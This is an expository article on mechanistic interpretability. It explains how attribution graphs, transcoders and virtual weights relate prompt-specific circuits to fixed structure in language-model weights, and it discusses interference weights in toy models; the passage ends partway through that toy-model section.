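# Relating Input-Specific Attribution Graphs to Structure in Neural Network Weights

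## What is an attribution graph, and what would count as structure in the weights?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model produced one output. Its nodes are parts of the model that were active while it processed a single piece of text, the prompt. Its edges measure how strongly one active part influenced another, or influenced the output directly. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws such graphs for openly available models. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia by the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues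 from five organizations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reviewed the method.

Each graph is specific to one prompt, but the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends. Researchers therefore ask whether the graphs reveal some organisation in the weights or only show how the model used them on a particular prompt.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

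The models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and a final matrix converts the last token's vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes the model more likely to output that token next. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations, which differ with every input. The weights are the numbers in the matrices that multiply these vectors.

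Work on attribution graphs follows the description of this architecture in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every token position has a residual stream, the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying the stream's vector by one matrix, and "writes" to it by multiplying the layer's result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. Each layer is either an attention layer or an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between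 the two multiplications are the layer's neurons.

An attention head computes an attention pattern, which determines how much each earlier position contributes, and separately transforms the information it moves from those positions. Given the pattern, the transformation is just matrix multiplication. Attribution graphs treat these two operations very differently.

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the matrix an early layer writes with can be multiplied by the matrix a later layer reads with. The product is a set of virtual weights, which give the strength of the direct connection between units in the two layers, however many layers lie between them, and do not depend on the prompt. If people could interpret the units at both ends, a table of virtual weights would describe much of the model.

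### Features and superposition

Most neurons in a language model are poor candidates for such units because they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in activation space that each respond to one recognisable kind of input, such as Polish surnames or the ends of plural nouns.

The usual explanation for why single neurons are hard to interpret is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced this effect in small networks trained to compress 20 artificial features into 5 dimensions and then recover them. When every feature was always present, the network kept the 5 most important and ignored the others. As the features became rarer, the network began to store extra ones at angles to each other,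 at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. This overlap causes interference, in which one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. Interference does little harm when features are rare, because two rare features seldom occur together and the network's nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of noise.

From this they hypothesized that a real trained network is a noisy simulation of a much larger, sparser one, though they were careful about how far toy results carry over. If the hypothesis is right, there is a sparser network to look for, and the stored matrices are a compressed copy of it in which the individual connections overlap. The compression is severe. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

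### Transcoders and the replacement model

Researchers train a second, wider network on the model's activations to recover features from superposition. The best-known kind, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the activations it receives while keeping few of its units active. But it does not show how an MLP layer turns one set of features into the next. The first set still affects the second through the MLP's own neurons, and the strength of that effect changes with the input.

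Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explored a way round the difficulty. A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active network that imitates an MLP layer: it receives the layer's input $x$ and has to predict the layer's output. It computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec},$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. Every feature thus has an encoder vector (its row of $W_{enc}$), which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector (its column of $W_{dec}$), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises the squared error between the transcoder's output and the true MLP output plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, and the penalty keeps most features at zero on any given token.

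When transcoders replace the MLPs, the direct connection between a feature in one layer and a feature in a later layer is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector, which is the same for every input. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on one layer of a 410-million-parameter model, they judged 41 of 50 randomly chosen transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. Because the sample was small and the researchers rated the features themselves, this is better evidence that transcoder features are as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features than that they are more interpretable.

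*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) changed the design to a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at a single layer but helps to predict the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest versions had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The main benefit is shorter explanations. On an analogy that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's country, per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, with each step reinforcing the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features at layer 1.

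That convenience is a drawback for anyone interested in the model's own weights. If the 18-layer model actually passes "Copenhagen" up through many layers, the cross-layer transcoder has a different causal structure from the model it imitates, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

The replacement model substitutes the transcoder for all the MLP layers and leaves attention unchanged. With the largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average text, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. That transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active. Errors also build up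 from layer to layer when the replacement runs by itself. The replacement differs too much from the original on such prompts to be studied in its place, so attribution graphs use a corrected version.

### Building a graph for one prompt

*Circuit Tracing* includes an attribution graph for a prompt about a fictional acronym. The prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the 18-layer model completes it with "DAG".

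The transcoder first replaces the MLP layers, as above. The researchers then run the prompt through the original model and record which features are active at each token position (on the order of a hundred). They also record the attention patterns and the divisors the model uses to normalise its vectors.

Next they freeze the attention patterns and the divisors at those recorded values. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer*, their paper on the open-source software, that this makes the input to each feature a linear function of the token embeddings and the features before it. Contributions then add, so one can divide a feature's input exactly among its sources. However, the graph no longer shows why attention went where it did. For example, when a text mentions a character called Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally".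 The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" token but leaves out the interesting part, how the model found that token. Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts where this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

At every layer and position, the researchers subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from the true MLP output and add the difference back as a constant, which becomes an error node. With these corrections, the resulting model, which Ameisen and colleagues call the local replacement model, reproduces every activation and logit of the original on this prompt. Error nodes influence later nodes, but no nodes influence them and nobody can interpret them, so tracing back through the graph stops at an error node. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes,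 so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

The software then computes the edges by working backwards from each target node through the frozen model to find the direct effect of every earlier node. For a feature, this effect is its activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target on that prompt. The graph's nodes are token embeddings, active features, errors and output logits. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

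Pruning cuts these down. The algorithm takes the absolute values of the edges and rescales them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1, which gives a matrix $A$. The influence of one node on another along paths of every length is then an entry of

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then keeps those of their edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The threshold is a choice that affects how much of the graph a reader sees. For another acronym prompt, the default left 55 nodes, while a threshold that kept more of the influence left 236.

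In the last step, people group and label the features, mostly by hand. They name each feature based on the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, then merge features that play the same role on this prompt into a "supernode". For example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts, but on this prompt all that matters is that the word starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered the groupings they needed. The simplified graph for the acronym has three paths, which start at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, then to features that promote "DAG".

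Such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the local replacement model matches the original on its prompt by construction, and the match is therefore no evidence that the two work the same way. To test whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed the same activations in both models and compared the downstream effects. One layer later the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded with each further layer, so short paths through a graph are more reliable than long ones.

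### What one prompt leaves open

People who study the internals of models usually want to know about behaviour they have not yet seen. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues says that one aim is to predict unexpected behaviour that might surface once a model is in use. Even a perfectly accurate graph for one prompt does not determine what the model will do on prompts that nobody has traced.

Suppose, in an example from Dunefsky and colleagues, that an experiment on one input shows that a feature for Polish surnames causes a later feature to activate. The experiment can't determine whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether there are inputs on which the Polish-surname feature is active and the later one stays inactive. Anyone who wants to state what the later feature is for needs both answers.

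Lindsey and colleagues make the same point by comparing attribution graphs to execution traces, which record one run of a program rather than its algorithm. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without directly showing how it computes x + y. On a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, runs from Dallas through "Texas" features to features that promote "Austin", with some shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin. The graph leaves open how the model stores geographical facts in general.

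By default, an attribution graph shows only active features, so it omits connections that keep a feature inactive. In Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress features for declining to answer. On a question about Michael Jordan, the declining features are inactive and the graph omits them, although their suppression helps explain why the model answers. Researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about known names with prompts about invented ones.

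Ameisen and colleagues say the goal is interpretable units joined by interpretable edges that are valid globally, meaning on every input, but concede that their own graphs are valid only locally. The weights are the obvious place to look for the global version because they are the same for every input.

### Three meanings of "structure in the weights"

The phrase can refer to three different things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

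Structure in the weights can refer to a connection between features that recurs across contexts. In the Dallas example, the link from "Texas" to "Austin" would recur if the same Texas feature promoted the same Austin feature in a list of state capitals, in a question about the Texan legislature and in a French text. Showing this requires both a virtual weight between the two features and evidence that the model relies on it in many contexts. A large weight alone is not enough, because millions of features share one residual stream and practically every pair has some virtual weight. Many of these are interference weights, which exist because feature directions overlap and which are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Because the features belong to a transcoder, the weight is also partly a property of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues note that global weights are informative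 about the algorithms of the replacement model, "though not necessarily the underlying model".

Structure can also mean a part of the weight matrices that can be separated from the rest of the weights, or parameters. Parameter decomposition looks for such parts by writing the weights as a sum, with the parts chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for each input. If it succeeds, deleting the other parts leaves the output on that input much the same. *Circuit Tracing* mentions an early form of this work among the alternatives to dictionaries that had shown initial success at small scale.

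Structure in the weights can also mean matrices in which most entries are zero. A model with such matrices has few connections, and a reader could in principle follow them one at a time. Ordinary training does not produce these matrices, so researchers have to impose the zeros. This property is different from sparseness among virtual weights, which are the connections between features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports an experiment in which researchers rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as roughly 331 million virtual weights, then removed the 70% with the least effect on the output. The model's loss, its average prediction error, rose by only 0.01 nats. Many of the connections between features in that model are therefore dispensable, but this does not show that any entries in its stored matrices are zero.

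A small calculation shows how much the last two meanings can differ. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues observe that the residual stream has no preferred axes, so rotating it along with every matrix that touches it doesn't change the model's behavior. Take a two-by-two matrix that reads from the stream and writes back to it, with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees gives all four entries a magnitude of one half. The matrix no longer contains zeros, but it still reads along one direction and writes along one direction, so it is just as simple a separable part as before. Conversely, a matrix can be 99% zeros and have no part that any input could do without, because every input uses all the remaining entries. A recurring connection may not be separable either, because the neurons that carry it may carry hundreds of others too. The link from Texas to Austin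 could be perfectly reliable across contexts even if no set of parameters could be removed to break it while leaving the model's other geographical knowledge intact.

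## Which part of a graph's edge comes from the weights and which from the prompt?

An edge in an attribution graph is a single number, the product of several quantities. Some change with every prompt, and others are fixed after training. A little algebra separates the two kinds, starting from what makes a feature active.

### The edge formula

Take a transcoder feature $t$ at one token position. The transcoder computes the dot product of the feature's encoder vector $e_t$ with the normalised residual stream at that position and adds a bias $b_t$. The result is the feature's pre-activation,

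$$h_t = \frac{e_t \cdot x}{n} + b_t,$$

where $x$ is the residual stream vector and $n$ is the divisor that normalises it. A nonlinear function then sets the feature's activation to zero if the pre-activation is too low.

The vector $x$ is the sum of everything that earlier parts of the model have written to the stream. One term of the sum comes from an earlier feature $s$ at the same position, which writes its decoder vector $d_s$ multiplied by its activation $a_s$. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the part of $h_t$ that comes directly from $s$ is

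$$a_s \times \frac{d_s \cdot e_t}{n}.$$

The activation $a_s$ depends on the prompt, but the dot product $d_s \cdot e_t$, which is the virtual weight between the two features, is the same on every prompt. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so $d_s$ is the sum of the decoder vectors for all the layers between $s$ and $t$.

Dunefsky and colleagues introduced this split in 2024 and called the two factors input-dependent and input-invariant. Their derivation ignores the bias and makes two assumptions that limit what a graph can reveal about weights. The target feature has to be active, since otherwise the nonlinear function removes the contribution, and the transcoder has to approximate the MLP well enough to replace it.

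The general formula, which Ameisen and colleagues use for every edge that starts at a feature, is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $w_{s \to t}$ is the local weight, the amount by which the pre-activation of $t$ would change per unit of activation in $s$ if the attention patterns and divisors stayed at their values on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, apart from any bias. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses "virtual weight" for the whole of $w_{s \to t}$, including the prompt's attention patterns. A "virtual weight" may therefore be fixed in one paper but change from prompt to prompt in another.

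For a direct path, the local weight is the virtual weight divided by $n$. On a given prompt, the same $n$ divides every direct contribution to the target, so it doesn't change their ranking. Comparisons between layers are less reliable because in many models, including the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied, the residual stream vector gets longer from layer to layer and $n$ grows with it. What a feature writes therefore has less effect the later another feature reads it, and two equal virtual weights at different depths can produce quite different edges.

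### Paths through attention

A direct path exists only between features at the same token position. Information reaches other positions through attention heads. A head multiplies the residual stream at the position it reads from by its output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ and by its attention $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, then adds the result to the stream at the position it writes to. The contribution of $s$ to $t$ through one head is, leaving normalisation aside,

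$$a_s \times \alpha \times (e_t^{\top} W_{OV} \, d_s).$$

Like the virtual weight, the output-value product in brackets does not depend on the prompt. The attention $\alpha$ depends on the prompt and does not appear in any table of virtual weights.

Adding up all the routes gives the local weight:

$$w_{s \to t} = d_s \cdot e_t + \sum_{h} \alpha_h \, (e_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h} \, d_s) + \dots$$

The dots stand for paths that pass through two or more heads in successive layers. Each path's term is the product of the attention values and output-value matrices of all its heads. If $s$ and $t$ are at different positions, the direct term disappears and every remaining term contains at least one attention value. In the acronym graph, for example, the edges from the features on "Digital" to the later features that promote the letter D depend on how strongly some head attended to "Digital" on that prompt.

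An example with made-up numbers shows how an edge can change between prompts while the weights stay fixed. Suppose two features at the same position have a virtual weight of 0.5, and one head attending to its own position also connects them, with an output-value product of 0.8. On the first prompt, the source feature has an activation of 4 and the head's attention is 0.3. The direct path contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2.0, and the path through the head contributes 4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.96. On a second prompt, the attention rises to 0.9, so the path through the head contributes 2.88. A third prompt keeps that attention but halves the activation, which halves both contributions, to 1.0 and 1.44.

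| Prompt | Activation | Attention | Direct part | Part through the head | Edge | Local weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.96 | 2.96 | 0.74 |
| Second | 4 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.88 | 4.88 | 1.22 |
| Third | 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.44 | 2.44 | 1.22 |

The third prompt has the smallest edge, even though its local weight is well above that of the first. Ranking connections by their edges in a graph therefore mixes the effects of weights, attention and activation. Dividing each edge by the source's activation gives the local weight, which still combines the two fixed numbers, 0.5 and 0.8, with the attention. Recovering those numbers requires computing each product separately from the matrices, which is easy for a single head but, as explained below, hard for a real model.

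The formula also affects how much an experiment on one edge can prove. To test a graph, researchers change a feature's activation in the original model and check whether other features change as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if researchers hold attention fixed, this test is almost bound to confirm a direct edge, because the experiment and the edge both multiply the same decoder vector by the same encoder vector. Effects further along the graph are more informative. If a graph shows A exciting B and B exciting C, inhibiting A is almost bound to lower B, so only the effect on C tests the graph.

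### What the activation threshold hides

The formula is linear in the activations of earlier features only up to the target's pre-activation. The nonlinear function then determines whether the target is active, and by default an inactive target has no node in the graph. If the source is inactive, $a_s$ is zero, so the edge is zero however large the weight. A weight can therefore appear in a graph only when the features at both ends are active on that graph's prompt.

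A single graph leaves out nearly all pairs of features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, which form about 50 trillion pairs. On an average token, 88 features are active, and these form 3,828 pairs. Even if each of 100 tokens activated a different set of features, those 8,800 features would form about 39 million pairs, less than one in a million of the total. Many of the missing pairs don't matter, because their features never occur together. But we can't tell from one graph whether the model never uses a missing connection or just doesn't use it on this prompt.

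The omissions are also lopsided, because the graph shows inhibition only when the inhibition fails to turn off its target. Suppose a target has a threshold of zero, and one source contributes +3 to it while another contributes −2. The pre-activation is 1, so the target is active and the graph shows both edges. If the second source contributes −5 instead, the pre-activation is −2, so the target is inactive and the graph omits the node and both edges. This is why graphs of Haiku answering a question about Michael Jordan leave out the suppression of the features for declining to answer.

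If researchers suspect that an inactive feature matters, they can add it to the graph. Finding candidates among tens of millions of inactive features is harder. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that are "one ablation away" from being active, meaning that removing one other feature would activate them. The inactive target in the example above qualifies, because removing the inhibitor would raise its pre-activation from −2 to 3. Averaging over many prompts does not solve the problem by itself, because the usual average of direct edges, expected residual attribution, counts a connection only on tokens where the target is active.

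The threshold does allow some conclusions that hold across many prompts at once, however. Ameisen and colleagues derive one from their study of addition. Consider prompts of the form "a+b=", and suppose that the pre-activation of some feature at the "=" token is the sum of one contribution from the first number and one from the second. Writing $h(a,b)$ for that pre-activation,

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4),$$

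because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature that detects a sum of 5 would have to be active for 1+4 and 2+3, which puts both terms on the left above the threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it too, so the feature would also respond to 1+3 or 2+4, whose sums are 4 and 6. No feature can detect a sum in one step from separate features for the two numbers. There has to be an intermediate step, and the researchers did find intermediate features that respond to particular combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. The argument rules out a whole class of mechanisms without tracing a single prompt, but it relies on each number contributing the same amount whatever the other number is, which would fail if attention changed from one sum to the next.

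### Explaining the attention factor

The attribution graphs described so far include attention patterns but don't explain them. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output, even though the model has to take it into account. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where heads attend, an effect that is lost when they freeze the attention patterns.

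Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. Their method starts from the way a head computes attention. For every pair of positions, the head first computes a score

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK} \, x_k,$$

where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the query position, which will receive information, $x_k$ is the stream at the key position, from which the head may copy, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix of fixed weights. A function called softmax then converts a position's scores into attention values that add up to 1.

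If each residual stream vector is a sum of feature vectors $v_i$ multiplied by their activations $a_i$, plus a bias and an error, the score expands into a sum over pairs of features:

$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK} \, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i \, a_j \, (v_i^{\top} W_{QK} \, v_j) + \text{terms with biases and errors}.$$

Each term in the sum is a query-key attribution, which explains why the head attended where it did in terms of a pair of features, one at each position. The term again has fixed and prompt-dependent factors: two activations that come from the prompt, and one number, $v_i^{\top} W_{QK} v_j$, that depends only on the weights and the choice of features. In the many current models that use rotary position embeddings, the matrix also depends on the tokens' positions, so the number is fixed only for a given arrangement of tokens. Such products can also use other units in place of features, including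 the subcomponents that parameter decomposition produces.

A query-key attribution is useful only if we know which heads carried a given edge. Which heads did so is hard to compute with transcoder graphs, because the number of paths between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path can pass through any one of the heads at each layer or bypass them all. Across five layers there are 13⁵, or 371,293, possible paths, before counting the token positions a path might visit.

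Kamath and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Several heads can still contribute to an edge, but not through chains of heads. Each head's share, which they call its head loading, is the product of the two features' activations, the head's attention and its fixed output-value product.

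Kamath and colleagues' graphs explain more about attention than the earlier ones did, but less about fixed connections through the MLPs. Without transcoders, the path between two features runs through the MLP's own neurons again, so the strength of the connection depends on the prompt. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their attributions may be "highly 'local'" as a result. They also tried two designs that add attention features without this drawback, but these accumulated so much reconstruction error that error nodes dominated the attributions.

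In the text about Aunt Sally, the original graph only traced Haiku's final "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" token. Query-key attributions showed that the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already copied information from the word "Aunt" to the "Sally" token, which gave it a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced that feature on the "Sally" token, but only inside the score calculation of the important heads, about 3 to 10% of all heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts. They needed to intervene on this many heads partly because other heads seemed to compensate. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough.

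In some cases attention accounts for almost the whole difference between two prompts. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that lead to the answer receive strong input from the "banana" token, mostly from fairly generic noun features, which do not explain why the answers differ. The difference lies in which attention heads carry the edges. Concordance heads attend to "banana" when the colour fits, and discordance heads attend to it when the colour does not. Banana and yellow features together raise the attention scores of the concordance heads and lower those of the discordance heads, while banana and red features do the opposite. When Kamath and colleagues weakened a yellow feature and strengthened a red one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads behaved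 the same way when the model judged whether 18+5=23.

This case also includes a check against the model's weights. If the concordance heads respond to matches in general, their $W_{QK}$ matrices should tend to give pairs of features positive products, and those of the discordance heads should tend to give negative ones. Kamath and colleagues found this tendency both in the products and in the matrices' eigenvalues, which do not depend on any choice of features and so cannot be an artefact of the autoencoders. It is only a tendency, in a few heads chosen for their behaviour on particular prompts, but it links a mechanism traced on those prompts to a property of matrices that the model uses on every prompt.

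The method explains attention scores, but the attention a token receives also depends on the other tokens' scores. If a head gives one token a score of 2 and the only other token a score of 0, the first token receives 88% of the attention. If the other token's score is 4, the first receives 12%, although its own score and every term in it are unchanged. Kamath and colleagues can list the attributions for the other positions too, but a person still has to work out which of them mattered. Error nodes also remain a problem. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the method showed that heads attended to the right option because of features that mark correct answers. It could not show in detail how the model had computed those features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

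Attribution through attention can also be spread over many heads. In one case reported in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), more than forty heads were needed to account for 80% of it. After further training that pushed most attention values to zero, five were enough. Over ten graphs, reaching 90% took on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions in the retrained model than in the ordinary GPT-2. The new graphs are much easier to read, but they describe the retrained model, which may divide the computation among its heads differently from the original.

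### Transcoder weights and the model's own weights

Only some of the numbers that are fixed, in the sense of being the same on every prompt, belong to the model. These are the output-value matrices, the query-key matrices and the token embeddings. The encoder and decoder vectors are also fixed, but they belong to the transcoder, which researchers trained separately after the model was finished. The virtual weight for a direct path between two features is a product of just these two kinds of vector. The matrices inside the model's MLP layers, which hold a large share of its parameters, do not appear in the formula for any edge between features.

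A transcoder is trained to produce the same outputs as the MLP layers on a body of text, but it need not compute them in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with no error on its training text might have learned a fundamentally different function, which would show up as large errors on other kinds of text. With a cross-layer transcoder, a direct connection may also stand for a chain of several MLP layers, as with the Copenhagen features.

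How much the two sets of weights differ in practice is an open question. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". Each neuron has its own read and write vectors in the MLP's matrices. If a transcoder feature is close to a neuron, its encoder and decoder vectors should be close to that neuron's read and write vectors. A virtual weight between two such features would then be close to one computed from the model's own weights.

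The paper also describes replacement models built from the original neurons, which keep only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and add various learned corrections to the result. The transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs about as well as these models did, with an error between those of two of them. Despite the similar reconstruction error, putting transcoders into the model changed its output probabilities substantially more than any neuron-based version did.

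This seems to conflict with the results of Ameisen and colleagues, whose transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but the two teams tested neurons differently, which may explain the disagreement. Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a threshold to zero without trying to correct the output. They also considered how interpretable the units were, which a comparison of output probabilities does not measure. Either way, a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that a transcoder's connections are the model's connections.

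Error nodes hold whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. A feature contributes a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, but an error node's vector is itself different on every prompt. The error node's influence on a later feature therefore doesn't split into a part from the weights and a part from the prompt the way a feature's influence does. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states that the local replacement model behaves identically to the original only on the input for which it was built, since the stored errors would be wrong on any other prompt.

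The replacement score indicates how much is missing from a graph. It is the fraction of the influence from the prompt's tokens to the output that travels along paths with no error nodes. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 with their largest cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Even in the cross-layer transcoder's graph, about two fifths of the influence passes through at least one error node, which nobody can interpret.

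Newer designs have raised the score somewhat. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) tests a cross-layer transcoder that keeps the 360 strongest features per token across all layers. Over 100 prompts, it scored 0.04 higher than a version that keeps the same total but selects the strongest features in each layer separately. The score can be misleading, however, because a transcoder with a different activation function came second in the same comparison even though it reconstructed the MLP outputs worst of the four designs. It had 452 active features per token, and the extra features gave influence more paths around the error nodes.

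## Why can large weights between features mislead, and do usage statistics correct them?

The virtual weight is the only factor in a direct edge that stays the same from prompt to prompt. One way to look for structure in the weights without using prompts is therefore to compute one feature's virtual weights to all the others and examine the largest. Ameisen and colleagues tried this in the 18-layer model with a feature that promotes the names of games. A few of its strongest connections made sense, such as one to a feature for ultimate frisbee, but many others were to features with no clear relation to games.

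The weights on those odd connections are calculated correctly. If the two connected features were active together, one would affect the other by the amount the weight gives. But many of these weights are interference weights, which exist only because feature directions overlap.

### How overlap between features spreads to the weights

A direct virtual weight is a dot product, so any overlap between the two directions makes it nonzero. We can roughly estimate the size of accidental products using random vectors. The dot product of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In a residual stream with 256 dimensions, that is 1/16, or about 0.06. Someone reading weights looks at the largest of many, and these can be well above 0.06 by chance. If we compare one feature with 4,096 random directions, about three of the products exceed 0.2.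 A genuine connection with a weight of 0.15 would rank below about thirty accidental ones.

Halving the typical dot product takes four times as many dimensions in the residual stream, and every added feature is another chance for a large product. Trained models don't place their features at random, because training pushes apart directions whose overlap raises the loss. But the calculation shows how large weights can get by chance alone, so a weight's size proves little by itself.

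When a weight matrix lies between two sets of features, the overlaps at both ends combine. A short note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) calls this weight superposition. Suppose that source feature $i$ has direction $u_i$, target feature $j$ has direction $v_j$, and the connection the model needs between them, the ideal weight, is $W^*_{ij}$. A simple way to store all the ideal weights in one matrix is

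$$W = \sum_{i,j} W^*_{ij}\, v_j u_i^{\top}.$$

To read the connection from source $k$ to target $l$ back out of the matrix, we multiply by their directions. If all directions have length 1, the result is

$$v_l^{\top} W u_k = W^*_{kl} + \sum_{(i,j) \neq (k,l)} W^*_{ij}\,(u_i \cdot u_k)(v_j \cdot v_l).$$

The first term is the ideal weight, and the sum is interference from other connections. Suppose the only nonzero ideal weight is 1, from a Texas feature to an Austin feature. Another source overlaps with Texas by 0.3, and another target overlaps with Austin by 0.4. The virtual weight between these two is then 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, although their ideal weight is zero. One real connection thus creates small virtual weights between other features that overlap with its source and target, and with thousands of real connections these weights add up.

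Not every copy does damage. The 2023 note observes that weights, unlike features, seem able to interfere constructively. For example, if the overlapping source is a feature for Houston, a weak push towards Austin might be useful. This possibility makes interference harder to define.

### Toy networks in which the right weights are known

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the problem in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, using networks small enough that they knew which connections should exist. They describe the note as preliminary and ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence.

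Their first network is the one from the 2022 work on superposition, which compresses features into fewer dimensions with a matrix $W$ and recovers them with its transpose:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b).$$

Olah and colleagues point out that we can read it as a circuit that connects each feature only to itself. The virtual weights are the entries of $U = W^{\top}W$. The diagonal entries are the real weights, and the rest are interference.

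In one experiment, a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature active 2% of the time, was trained twice from different random seeds. The weights connecting each feature to itself were clearly positive both times, but the remaining weights, which are interference, were unrelated between the two runs. Anthropic researchers had earlier seen a similar pattern when they compared two small language models, which is one reason to think that interference weights exist outside toy models. The comparison also suggests a way to identify real weights, which is to train a model twice and trust the weights that agree. Longer training made this test somewhat less clear because the interference weights became more structured, though only the real weights matched perfectly.

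In that network anyone could find the real weights by taking the largest. Language models are less convenient. The note gives the example of a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, whose sensible and nonsensical connections overlap in size. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues replaced the identity circuit with

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(A x + v),$$

where $A$ is a random, mostly empty matrix and every entry of $v$ is −0.1. They compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions. $A$ consists of 8 blocks of 16 features each, with a tenth of the possible connections present within a block, which makes about 200 real connections among 16,384 virtual weights. In this network the real weights and the interference weights do overlap in size, so no cutoff on size separates them.

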